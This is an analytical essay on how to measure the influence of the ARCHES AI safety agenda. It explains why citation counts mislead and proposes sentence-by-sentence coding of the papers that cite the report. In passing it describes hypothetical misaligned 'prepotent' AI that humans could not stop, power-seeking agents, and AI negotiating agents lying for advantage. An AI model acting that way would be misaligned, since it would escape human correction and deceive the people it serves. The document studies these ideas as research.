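# Why citation counts mislead when scoring the ARCHES research agenda

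## What ARCHES proposed and what a score of it should measure

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a report for AI developers on how technical AI research bears on the survival of humanity. It describes twenty-nine research directions and explains how progress on each might lower the risk of human extinction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Critch was a research scientist, announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020). Critch explains on his personal website that he co-authored it because extreme risks from AI seemed neglected relative to how important they might become.

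People who want to know whether a research agenda made a difference will probably look first at its citation count. For ARCHES that count is small and easy to misread, because a paper can cite the report for its central concept, its scheme of categories, or one of its twenty-nine directions. People familiar with the report tend to assume that most citations are for the concept and the categories, but no published study seems to have checked.

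### Prepotent AI

The central concept is prepotence. An AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment meets two conditions. First, it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing only the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

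The first condition on its own roughly matches "transformative AI", a term that the funder Open Philanthropy already used, and the second narrows it. ARCHES deliberately leaves intelligence out of both. It avoids starting from "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, because a system could be dangerous with much less. Such a system might out-research the world's scientists and engineers, copy itself faster than civilisation could respond, or talk nations into ceding control of their resources. ARCHES compares the self-copying system to a virus that kills a large animal, which only has to get past the immune system and need not be cleverer than its host. CHAI accordingly described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier.

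ARCHES uses the term "misaligned prepotent AI" for a prepotent system that humans could not survive. It argues that we should expect this outcome by default because humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a small range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most of the states that an unstoppable process could push the planet into would therefore be fatal to humans, unless somebody had taken great care over the process beforehand. ARCHES does not claim to know how much care would be enough.

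ARCHES then asks how anyone could come to deploy a misaligned prepotent AI system, and sorts the answers by what the developers knew and wanted. There may be no single team responsible. If there is one, it may not have recognized that the system was prepotent, or that it was misaligned. It may also have known both and either lost control of the release or released the system deliberately. Four social conditions make these events more likely: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, the weakening of human abilities through reliance on machines, and a public discussion too impaired to deal with the risk. ARCHES argues for each research direction mostly by showing which of these events or conditions it could help prevent.

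### The delegation categories and the twenty-nine directions

ARCHES treats the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. This gives four categories, with the humans named first. In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system. Single/multi has one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single has several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi has several of both. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that a system could treat it as one person.

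ARCHES prefers "delegation" to the more common "alignment" because it extends more easily to cases with several people or AI systems. It is fairly clear what it would mean for one system to be aligned with one person. With many systems, it is unclear whether each must be aligned with its own user or the whole collection must be. ARCHES also expects these cases to arise quickly, because once a powerful system serves one person well, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to reproduce it. Much of the earlier technical work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on the single/single case, with one person and one system.

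ARCHES also distinguishes between comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension is the human ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down. The chapters on single/single, single/multi and multi/single delegation are each divided this way, but the multi/multi chapter is not.

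Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, belongs to single/single comprehension, and Direction 6, preference learning, belongs to single/single instruction. Direction 10, corrigibility (roughly, a system's openness to shutdown and repair), belongs to single/single control. Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, belongs to multi/multi delegation and concerns how people could keep enough control in a world of many interacting artificial agents.

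When a direction is useful in several places, ARCHES puts it in the earliest one. For example, Direction 5, predictive models of bounded rationality, covers what a reasoner with limited computing power can and cannot work out. ARCHES files it under single/single comprehension, gives it no scenario of its own, and justifies it entirely by its usefulness to other directions, including preference learning, security against hackers who would reprogram a system, and Direction 29. The benefit of a result on bounded rationality might therefore appear in work on another direction, and a scorer who counted only work labelled with Direction 5 would miss it.

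Direction 2 is a good example of how ARCHES handles a topic. The goal is a system whose stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90% of the statements it assigns a probability between 89% and 91% turn out to be true. ARCHES compares a poorly calibrated system to a salesman who claims a better than 95% chance of doubling for many investments. Only 65% of them double, and a sensible client stops believing his percentages. The intended use is to ask for a calibrated probability that a system is aligned or not prepotent before anyone deploys it. The discussion then cites existing research and ends with a possible harm, that better calibration could speed up AI development and then fail on the systems that matter most.

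### What the authors disclaimed

In the preface and introduction of ARCHES, Critch and Krueger do not argue for any ranking of the twenty-nine directions. They say that they sampled the directions from varied areas of research and expect people to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction. They also warn in the abstract that major developments could fail to benefit existential safety if people deploy them without forethought and oversight. In a later forum post, Critch rated several research areas by how much working in them might reduce existential risk. He used "areas" for topics that already had groups of people working on them, and "directions" for ways he would like to see those areas move.

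These disclaimers matter for scoring because, if the authors expected a direction to flourish anyway, we learn little about them from its success. ARCHES already listed nine papers from 2016 to 2018 on uncertainty and calibration in machine learning for Direction 2. Calibration research after 2020 had its own momentum and commercial uses.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a scorer gives a 20% chance that ARCHES led people to work on a certain direction. If it did, visible activity on that direction is almost certain, say 98%. For a popular topic like calibration, activity was almost certain even without ARCHES, say 95%. Observing activity then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and raises the scorer's 20% to 20.5%. For an obscure topic with only a 10% chance of activity without ARCHES, the same observation multiplies the odds by 9.8 and raises the 20%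 to about 71%. How strongly later work indicates influence therefore depends almost entirely on how likely that work was without the report, and many of the directions in ARCHES are popular.

### Three outcomes that a score should separate

One can sort what happened after 2020 by asking what would have happened had Critch and Krueger never published.

Framing influence means that without ARCHES, later authors would have used other words, categories or questions, though their research might have been exactly the same. An early example is *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (October 2020), a personal blog post. Its author had heard Critch on a Future of Life Institute podcast and was impressed by his distinctions between delegation and alignment and between prepotent AI and superintelligence. The link from ARCHES to the blogger's vocabulary is clear because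 the blogger describes it.

Direction-level uptake means that, without ARCHES, some research on a direction would not have begun or would have been noticeably different. Most people mean this when they ask whether an agenda "worked". It is harder to see from outside, because the evidence is usually a decision someone made before any paper existed.

Independent convergence means that research matching a direction would have existed in the same form without ARCHES. The research may be excellent and may show that the authors were right about what was worth doing, but they did not cause it.

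A single paper can show more than one of these. A team might borrow the label "multi/multi" from ARCHES for its introduction but report experiments it had planned long before reading ARCHES. The introduction then shows framing influence and the experiments show convergence, so a scorer who must give the whole paper one label will mislabel one of them.

Deciding what would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgement. In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI) in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They excluded papers that would likely have been written even without such safety concerns, and they called judging motivation inherently subjective. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy proposed some papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, one of the compilers replied that this work would probably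 exist even if nobody were motivated by transformative AI, but added "maybe that's wrong?" and included the papers for the time being. Riedel and Deibel were judging whether a whole field's concerns had made a difference. It is harder to judge whether one document within that field did, because a researcher who already worried about extinction could have found the same topic in another agenda.

### How a citation count comes about

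A citation index collects documents, extracts their reference lists, tries to match each reference to a record in its own catalogue, and counts the matches. The documentation of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, defines its count as the number of citations to a work and describes a link to a list of the citing works. The list is more useful than the count, which gives a passing mention the same weight as a paper built on Direction 17. The count also covers the whole report, so no index can supply a separate one for Direction 17.

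Citation indexes give different counts for the same paper, partly because they cover different literature. For one of its articles, PeerJ's *Citation sources* page shows 71 citations in Crossref, a registry to which publishers submit their reference lists, and 36 in Scopus, a commercial database with selected contents. For another article, PeerJ shows 13 in Crossref and 10 in Scopus. The ratio varies between articles, so there is no standard correction for converting one count to the other.

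ARCHES is available both on the preprint server arXiv and on Critch's own website, and the reference that Critch and Krueger supply for others to copy names the website. A citation index may merge the two versions, split the citations between two records, or fail to match some of them. An automated count can also come from the wrong paper. Riedel and Deibel, who gathered counts from Google Scholar with an automated tool, noticed this in a couple of cases and corrected the numbers by hand. The tool also didn't provide the dates of the citations, so its counts can't be used to look for a rise after a particular event.

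An aggregator page stored in May 2026 shows 44 citations for ARCHES, but the figure is second-hand and has no date of its own. If the index behind it differed from other indexes as much as Crossref and Scopus differ on the first PeerJ article, another index might show 22 or 87.

ARCHES's 44 citations are close to the average for AI safety articles. ETO's *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that tracks research output, gives an average of 45 citations for AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, against 21 for AI articles in general, using data from December 2024. The comparison is rough because a few very famous papers can pull an average far above the typical case. ETO's average also covers an estimated 31,270 articles, while Riedel and Deibel, who defined the field more narrowly and covered a somewhat different span of years, had fewer than a thousand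 items in their database. They warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and they listed ARCHES among review articles, which others often cite as a pointer to a whole subject.

The 44 citations average about one and a half per direction across the twenty-nine directions. Even if every citing author had a particular direction in mind, which is unlikely, adding or removing one or two papers would change the ranking.

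### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, twelve papers cite ARCHES in connection with direction X, but each only mentions X's delegation category in its introduction. No paper cites ARCHES in connection with direction Y, but two research teams read about Y in the report and started projects they would not otherwise have started.

A funder who used citation counts to decide which direction ARCHES had set in motion would wrongly choose X, which has twelve citations to Y's none, even though Y has two cases of direction-level uptake and X has none. The twelve citations do suggest framing influence, but the credit for it belongs to the whole category, so X has no better claim to it than any other direction in that category. To find this out, the scorer has to read the sentences in which the twelve papers mention ARCHES.

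Y's record could be empty without anyone having acted in bad faith. The two teams may not have published yet, or they may have published on a forum that the indexes do not cover. They may also have cited the technical papers that ARCHES recommends as starting points for Y but not ARCHES itself, even though it led them to Y. This is normal in technical papers, which use references to credit methods. Reading the papers that cite ARCHES would not identify these teams. Someone would have to ask them, or follow what people who had read ARCHES worked on next.

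## How citing papers use ARCHES, sentence by sentence

A citation context is the sentence in which a paper mentions a work, plus any surrounding text needed to understand it. In citation-context coding, readers sort these passages into categories under a written rule, so that others can repeat the sorting and compare results. For ARCHES, a scorer would extract every passage that mentions the report from the papers that cite it and assign each passage a code. A second coder would then code the passages without seeing the first coder's answers, and the two would settle their differences. With about 44 citing papers, this would probably take a few days.

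### Collecting the papers and finding the passages

The scorer should start by merging the lists of citing papers from several citation indexes and removing duplicates. Searching for keywords is a poor substitute, because other fields use the same words, and an author can write about many people delegating to many agents without having taken the idea from ARCHES. For example, a search for "delegation" would find *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which models many humans who each delegate to their own machine. But its introduction credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the problem of control, and the paper compares its model to economists' work on strategic delegation, which dates back to the 1980s.

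Finding the passages is hard because papers refer to their sources in different ways. A search for "Critch" finds the passage in a paper that cites by author and year, but in a paper with numbered references it finds only the entry in the reference list, and the coder must then search the text for the number. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites ARCHES as "CK20". It also lists the podcast interview with Critch, whose title contains the full title of ARCHES, so a search for that title finds both sources. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a 2021 essay by Critch directly above ARCHES, and a careless coder could attribute a mention of one to the other.

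Coders should also mark self-citations. Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), for example, so a mention of ARCHES there would be evidence of how his own thinking developed, but little evidence of whether ARCHES had reached anyone else.

### The codebook

A codebook gives each code a rule strict enough for two people to apply the same way. The codebook below has six codes, and the example sentences are invented.

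| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General background on existential risk | The passage cites ARCHES as one work on AI risk and takes nothing particular from it | "Concern about catastrophic risks from AI has grown," with a string of references |
| Prepotence | The passage uses the term or states both conditions of its definition | "A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent" |
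| Delegation category | The passage uses one of the four categories | "We study only the single/single case" |
| Other risk argument | The passage takes up another claim or scheme about how AI could cause a catastrophe | "Development races make careless deployment more likely" |
| Specific direction | The passage names one of the twenty-nine directions or describes it closely enough to identify it | "We test the proposal for calibrated confidence reports" |
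| Criticism | The passage disputes something in ARCHES | "Nobody could test in advance whether a system is prepotent" |

Some passages fit two codes. The example for criticism is also about prepotence, so a coder could put it in either row. A simple rule is to give criticism priority and note its target separately. Otherwise the more specific code applies, so a sentence that mentions both existential risk in general and Direction 17 counts for Direction 17. The scorer should then count papers as well as passages, because six mentions of multi/multi delegation may all come from one paper.

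The codes don't correspond neatly to framing influence, direction-level uptake and independent convergence. A background citation suggests little more than that the authors knew of ARCHES. Citations for prepotence, a delegation category or another risk argument are possible signs of framing influence. So is criticism, since authors who argue with a concept are addressing a question it raised. A citation for a specific direction is the best sign of uptake that this method can find, but authors often add references after finishing the research, so "We took up the proposal in Direction 10" is much better evidence than "see also".

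If a passage would lose nothing without its reference to ARCHES, the citation is probably a courtesy or a pointer to further reading.

### Three passages and their codes

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the usual ways of testing AI systems are inadequate and that evaluators should borrow methods from the cognitive sciences. In his first sentence, he says that interest in reducing the risks from AI has exploded, and cites six works, including ARCHES and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. He cites ARCHES as general background, and the sentence would be just as well supported without it.

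Burden holds that evaluation is a form of prediction, meant to tell us how a system will behave once people deploy it, and he warns that flawed tests could make developers too confident that a system is safe. This is close to the purpose of Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, but Burden doesn't cite ARCHES for the idea. A coder who went by the paper's topic would record a direction-level citation that isn't there.

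Koessler and Schuett (2023) wrote *Risk assessment at AGI companies* for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It reviews ten techniques that other industries use to assess risk. In their section on related work, they mention two earlier taxonomies of how someone might develop a dangerous AI system, then credit Critch and Krueger with a taxonomy for "the deployment of a misaligned power-seeking AI". This refers to the part of ARCHES on how someone could come to deploy a misaligned prepotent system.

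The passage cites ARCHES for a specific taxonomy, and deleting the reference would remove that taxonomy from the review's list. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend typologies and taxonomies to AGI companies, so they are citing ARCHES as an example of a technique they value. But they use the term "power-seeking" where ARCHES uses "prepotent". "Power-seeking" also appears in the title of Carlsmith's report from the year before.

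Koessler and Schuett explain power-seeking as aiming to accumulate resources, whereas prepotence concerns only a system's effects. A weak system could seek power without being prepotent, and a self-copying system could be prepotent without aiming to accumulate anything. The codebook counts a passage as a prepotence citation only if it uses the term or states both conditions of its definition, so this passage is another risk argument. A looser rule that accepted any reference to the part of ARCHES about prepotent AI would make it a prepotence citation. The strict rule seems better for measuring the influence of ARCHES's framing, because Koessler and Schuett kept the taxonomy but dropped the term.

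The ARCHES citation in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) doesn't fit any category in the codebook. Yampolskiy argues that humans can't fully control advanced AI. To define the problem, he first collects nearly forty definitions from other authors, including the definition of control from ARCHES's division into comprehension, instruction and control. Control isn't a delegation category, and it covers a whole group of directions, including corrigibility, rather than a single one. The definition isn't an argument about risk either.

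Yampolskiy's passage fits better under a new seventh code, for other definitions and terms, than under "other risk argument", which would hold almost anything if stretched to include it. The coders should add the new code before they code the remaining papers and then apply it to all of them. They may need an eighth code for papers that cite ARCHES for its method without using its concepts or following any of its directions. In their abstract, Critch and Krueger offer their treatment of the twenty-nine directions as a "highly rudimentary methodology" for judging how research might affect catastrophic risks.

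Yampolskiy's passage is weak evidence of framing influence even though he quotes ARCHES word for word. He lists the definitions in no particular order and combines them into his own, the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Several of the other definitions also include humans keeping control, so he would very likely have reached the same question without ARCHES.

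The table puts these three papers alongside the two reports that list ARCHES among their references.

| Paper | Year | Use of ARCHES | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 2020 | Quotes its definition of human/AI control in a long list of definitions | None of the six |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2022 | Lists it among the references | Not coded |
| Koessler and Schuett | 2023 | Cite it as a taxonomy of ways to deploy a misaligned AI | Other risk argument |
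| Burden | 2024 | Cites it with five other works on AI risk | General background |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | 2025 | Lists it among the references | Not coded |

The two reports have no code because a reference list shows only that a paper cites ARCHES. Of the three coded passages, one cites ARCHES as general background, one for another risk argument, and one for something outside the codebook. None cites it for prepotence, a delegation category or a specific direction, and none criticizes it.

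### What a sample of three can support

This is a convenience sample of papers that were easy to find, with one passage from the early part of each. Authors usually put general references in introductions and surveys of related work. If they did build on a research direction, the more informative mention might come later, where they explain their method.

Even if the three papers were a random sample, we could infer little from them about how many citing papers cite a direction. If a share p of all citing papers cite one, the chance that n randomly chosen papers all fail to do so is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest share still reasonably compatible with seeing none. For n = 3 this is 63%, so finding no direction in three papers is compatible with a majority of all citing papers citing one.

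The bound falls to 22% with twelve papers, and getting it below 10% takes 29. These figures assume a very large pool. If ARCHES has 44 citing papers, a sample of twelve is more than a quarter of them, and finding no direction in it would limit the number in the whole pool to about eight, or 18%. But reading all 44 would be simpler and would make an estimate unnecessary.

Under the strict rule, none of the three passages cites ARCHES for prepotence or the delegation categories. If half of all citing papers did, a random sample of three would include none of them 12.5% of the time, which is not unusual. If 80% did, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The sample therefore counts somewhat against the belief that nearly all citations are for these two ideas, but is weaker evidence against the belief that most are.

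However, even this depends on a single coding decision. If Koessler and Schuett's "power-seeking AI" counts as prepotence, the tally becomes one in three. When the true share is 80%, a random sample of three has one or fewer such papers about 10% of the time, so the evidence against the strong version mostly disappears. The belief is also still an open question because two reports are uncoded. If both cite ARCHES for prepotence or a delegation category, the total would be two out of five under the strict rule and three out of five under the loose one.

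### Why a second coder is needed

Careful people can disagree about how to code a passage like Koessler and Schuett's, so a scorer should know how often this happens. The percentage of passages that two coders put in the same category includes some agreement by chance, especially if both use the same code most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the amount by which the observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible excess.

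In an invented example, two coders each read 20 passages and code 12 as general background, 5 as other risk arguments and 3 as prepotence. If their choices were unrelated, the chance that both would pick general background for a given passage would be 12/20 × 12/20, or 36%. Adding the equivalent figures for the other two codes gives a chance agreement of (144 + 25 + 9)/400, or 44.5%. If the coders agree on 16 of the 20 passages, or 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.445)/(1 − 0.445), which is 0.64.

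Many researchers would consider a kappa of 0.64 acceptable, but with only 20 passages it is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.96. A single figure also may not show where the coders disagree. Here, they might agree on all 12 background passages, 3 passages about other risk arguments, and just 1 about prepotence. Of the remaining four passages, each coder would have labelled two as prepotence and the other two as another risk argument, with the two coders' labels reversed. Together they would have labelled five passages as prepotence but agreed on only one. Their kappa would still be 0.64, but their count of prepotence citations, which the scorer wanted, would be nearly worthless.

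Kappa can also be low when coders agree about nearly everything. Suppose two coders each label 18 of the 20 passages general background and the other 2 prepotence, and they agree on 18 passages. That is 90% agreement, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. This could easily happen with ARCHES if most citations turn out to be background. It is therefore best to publish the full table of each coder's codes for every passage, and to calculate kappa before the coders discuss their differences. They can then settle each disagreement by discussion or by asking a third person, and should record the reason so that they treat later cases the same way.

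Agreement between coders doesn't show that the codes measure influence. Burden discusses the same problem in AI testing as one of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people claim it measures. Two coders could agree that a passage cites ARCHES for multi/multi delegation even if its author had thought in those terms for years and added the reference at a reviewer's request. One could check this by asking some of the citing authors what they took from ARCHES and comparing their answers with the codes.

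### What happens in other fields

People have coded citations by hand for decades. In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan examined the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972. They judged about two-fifths of the references to be perfunctory, meaning that the citing article didn't really need them and they mostly acknowledged that other work existed. About one in seven references disputed the work it cited.

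If the same proportion held for ARCHES, about 18 of its 44 citations would be perfunctory. Physics articles from half a century ago are a poor guide to the exact number, and a broad report is probably more likely than a technical paper to attract perfunctory citations. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel, 2008) reviewed about 30 studies of why scientists cite and found that acknowledging an intellectual debt is only one of several motives. The studies differed so much in design that their results were hard to replicate. Classifying ARCHES's actual citations would therefore serve a scorer better than applying a percentage from another study.

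### Leaving the coding to a language model

A scorer could have a language model do the coding, which would help in comparing ARCHES with other agendas that have thousands of citations. The main difficulty is that citations for a specific direction may be rare, and even a fairly accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare.

Suppose that 2 of the 44 citing papers cite a direction, and that the model recognises such papers 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it would flag 1.8 of the 2 real cases and 2.1 of the other 42 papers. More than half of the direction-level citations it reported would then be false, even though its overall accuracy would be about 95%. A person could remove the false ones by reading the four or so flagged papers, but this wouldn't recover a real case that the model missed.

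A model whose training data covered ARCHES might also code a passage by what ARCHES says instead of what the citing author wrote. For example, it might assign the code for prepotence to a passage about "misaligned power-seeking AI" because ARCHES is about misaligned prepotent AI, even though the passage doesn't use the word. Asking the model to quote the exact words that justify each code would make such errors easier to catch. The scorer should also test the model on passages that two people have already coded, and check its results for each code separately. If the scorer is studying only ARCHES, there are so few citing papers that a model is more useful for finding the passages than for coding them.

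### Influence that leaves no citation

Citation-context coding misses people who never cite the report in a paper, such as the blogger who started using its vocabulary after hearing a podcast. It also misses researchers who changed their plans after a conversation or who read about ARCHES in someone else's summary.

Summaries may also have affected what people cite ARCHES for. The LessWrong forum's page for the report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, has a note about the summary in issue 103 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. According to the note, the summary left out the research directions because including them would have made it too long, and the introduction and categories seemed more important on average. Anyone who knew ARCHES only from this summary could have cited it for its categories but hardly for Direction 17. If coders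 find few citations for the directions, one reason may be that many readers never saw them, rather than that they read them and found them unhelpful.

This method also misses acknowledgements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on how AI systems and people could work together better, thanks Critch and 24 other people for their input. It doesn't specify what he contributed. He may have passed on ideas from ARCHES or only commented on a draft.

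The dates make it less likely that the published report had a large influence. An appendix contains the statement of purpose for a workshop on the same subject, which the authors circulated to potential co-organisers from 4 June 2020. CHAI had announced ARCHES only five days earlier, on 30 May. The authors could hardly have read a long report and planned a workshop around it in that time, although Critch could have discussed its ideas with them before it was published.

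## "Prepotent AI", a concept discussed largely outside citation indexes

Critch and Krueger define "prepotent" AI as AI that would transform the Earth unstoppably. The word is rare, and hardly anyone else uses it this way, so a scorer can search for it as well as for references to ARCHES. The search can include podcasts, blog posts and forum comments, which citation indexes mostly ignore.

### Searching for the term

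Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no paper after ARCHES that uses the term "prepotent AI". Such searches mostly match titles and abstracts, so the result suggests that no later arXiv paper has made prepotence its subject, though one could still use the term in its body.

A scorer could check the 44 or so citing papers by searching the full text of each for "prepoten", which also catches "prepotence" and "prepotency". A search beyond those papers would return many unrelated results. Psychologists use "prepotent response" for a habitual reaction that has to be suppressed, so papers that give psychological tests to language models may contain the word. MPAI, the abbreviation in ARCHES for misaligned prepotent AI, is also the name of an organisation that sets standards for audio and video coding. Critch and Krueger point out that direct translations of "prepotent" in several Romance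 languages mean "arrogant" or "despotic", so a search in Italian would return unrelated uses of the word. They also treat "unsurvivable AI" as equivalent to misaligned prepotent AI, so the scorer should search for that as well.

A scorer would learn much more from finding the term "prepotent AI" in a paper than from not finding it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that ARCHES influenced a paper, and that 5% of influenced papers use the term, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. Finding the term then multiplies the odds of influence by 500, which raises the probability from 20% to over 99%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by about 0.95, which lowers the probability only to about 19%.

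Even a match would show only that the term had reached the author, perhaps through somebody else's summary.

### How readers heard about ARCHES

Many people who discussed ARCHES online first learned of it from someone else's account. The *Alignment Newsletter* covered its introduction and categories but, to save space, left out its twenty-nine research directions. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a nearly two-hour interview recorded in 2020, had a similar emphasis. The host, Lucas Perry, introduces prepotent AI as a new concept of Critch's. According to the chapter list, they spend about 23 minutes on prepotent AI, its misaligned form and the types of risk it creates, and about eight on delegation and its four categories. Another 18 minutes cover research areas that industry may neglect, but no chapter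 title mentions any of the directions.

Perry says in his introduction that he especially valued the question of which safety problems commercial incentives will solve. That question does not depend on either of the two conditions for prepotence.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, by the blogger who took up Critch's vocabulary after hearing the podcast, goes further with the concept than most. It suggests that prepotence may be more useful than superintelligence for analysing existential risk, because a superintelligent system would arguably be such a risk only if it were prepotent. It then asks whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful idea. The idea seems meaningful, since ARCHES defines prepotence by the effects of deployment, and a superintelligent system would not be prepotent if people could still switch it off and undo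 its effects. The blogger also read ARCHES, but left its research directions out as beyond the essay's scope.

Another listener posted notes on the podcast to a forum. The listener credited Critch and Krueger with coining "prepotent AI", gave both parts of the definition, and added that such a system need not have general intelligence. The notes link to the *Alignment Newsletter* for a summary of the paper, so a reader could have learned the term and got a fair idea of ARCHES without opening the paper or seeing its research directions.

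One forum reader did cover the directions, in a long post that briefly describes each of the twenty-nine. The reader observed that the early directions are mostly about building safe systems, while many of the later ones are about tools to help people make good decisions. The reader also questioned the definition of misalignment, because drawing the line at human extinction leaves out some very bad outcomes that people would survive.

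The most revealing response may be a forum comment by someone who had listened to the podcast with a friend on a long drive. On the drive back, the two brainstormed about cases with more than one person or system. In one idea, everyone has an AI agent that knows its owner's preferences and negotiates with a central server, which searches for an agreement everybody likes. They worried that agents might lie to get a better deal, and suggested using secret random numbers so that an agent couldn't tell which lie would help. They also worried that powerful participants might reject any agreement that gave them only an equal share. The commenter admitted that they hadn't read ARCHES and that their ideas might therefore be "clueless".

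The comment is clear evidence of framing influence, because the two friends were working on questions that Critch had just put to them. But the commenter never uses the word "prepotent", and describes the four categories as kinds of "alignment problem", although Critch and Krueger had replaced "alignment" with "delegation". Even the podcast's list of chapters has "human frailty" where ARCHES has "human fragility", so a search for the exact phrase would miss it.

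| Where people discussed ARCHES | Uses "prepotent" | Covers individual directions |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute podcast | Yes | None in its chapter titles |
| *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* | Yes | No |
| Listener's notes on the podcast | Yes | No |
| Reader's long summary | Yes | All twenty-nine |
| Brainstorming comment | No | No |

A typical citation index would record none of these five. They show that people outside the authors' circle took an interest in prepotence, but most explain the concept without building on it. One exception is a reader's comment about an idea in ARCHES that the world could accumulate "AI-pollution", meaning publicly available algorithms and hardware that someone might eventually combine into misaligned prepotent AI. The reader asked whether anyone could recognise that potential without already knowing how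 to build such a system. That question is close to the subject of Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, which concerns what a research group would need to develop prepotent AI.

Critch's own account of ARCHES suggests why the term might do better on forums than in papers. On the podcast, he says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research agenda from 2016, still reads perfectly well if you pretend that existential risk is ridiculous. A paper about household robots can therefore cite it without taking any position on human extinction. Critch wanted ARCHES to keep extinction constantly in the reader's mind, and the term "prepotent" would hardly apply to a household robot. He also guessed that only a single-digit percentage of researchers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, would respond to existential risk by wanting to do something about it. If he was right,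 few of the people who write papers for such conferences had reason to use the term.

### A podcast in a reference list

Podcasts sometimes appear in reference lists. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by Joseph Carlsmith, lists both ARCHES and the interview with Critch. A citation index should count the reference to ARCHES but will probably drop the one to the podcast, because it is unlikely to have a matching record. But an author who had only heard the interview, and cited only that, would add nothing to the count for ARCHES, even though the whole interview is about ARCHES.

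A program that allows a few extra words in a title might make the opposite error and match the podcast to the paper, because the two titles overlap. If the citing author had listed only the podcast, this error would accidentally record a real case of ARCHES reaching someone.

A coder has to find the sentence that cites the interview to learn what Carlsmith took from it. His abstract states his main argument without the word "prepotent". He argues that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and that the problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered. Complete disempowerment is close to the second condition for prepotence, which is that no group of humans could stop what is happening.

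Carlsmith's argument is about agents that have goals and seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Critch and Krueger thought that Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence relied too heavily on AI systems being something like rational agents, so they defined prepotence to cover other cases. One example is an economy of automated companies in mining, forestry and manufacturing that trade with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. The economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single company wanted power and no single team had built it. A writer worried about such an economy therefore has more reason to use "prepotent" instead of "power-seeking" than a writer worried about ambitious agents does.

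### Does ARCHES stand for prepotence?

In *Cited Documents as Concept Symbols* (1978), the information scientist Henry Small argued that a document can become a symbol for an idea when enough authors cite it for that idea, so that they can cite it without explaining its contents. Small tested this on highly cited chemistry papers by reading the passages that cited them and measuring how much the citing authors agreed about what each paper stood for.

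The same test for ARCHES would measure the share of citing passages that use it for its most common purpose. If ARCHES were a symbol for prepotence, most passages would cite it for that. The three passages coded so far each cite it for a different purpose, so the share is one in three, the lowest possible with three passages. Counting Koessler and Schuett's taxonomy as prepotence would not change the share. Three passages are too few to settle the matter, but they give no sign that ARCHES has become a symbol for anything.

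The link seems much stronger in the other direction, since all four of the informal sources that use "prepotent" credit ARCHES or one of its authors. This is partly a result of how such sources are found, because a search for discussions of ARCHES would miss anyone who used the term without saying where it came from. The sociologist Robert Merton called the extreme form of this "obliteration by incorporation", where an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. If that had happened to prepotence, we would expect the word in the titles and abstracts of papers that don't cite ARCHES, but the arXiv searches found no such papers.

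### Rival terms

The idea behind prepotence caught on more than the word did. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of AI existential safety, describes a shift away from "superintelligence" towards concepts such as "transformative AI", which concern a system's impact more than its intelligence. The chapter says this shift happened because superintelligence is vague and because not every existential risk from AI depends on it. Critch and Krueger also gave the second reason, but Open Philanthropy was using "transformative AI" by 2016, so the shift could have happened without them.

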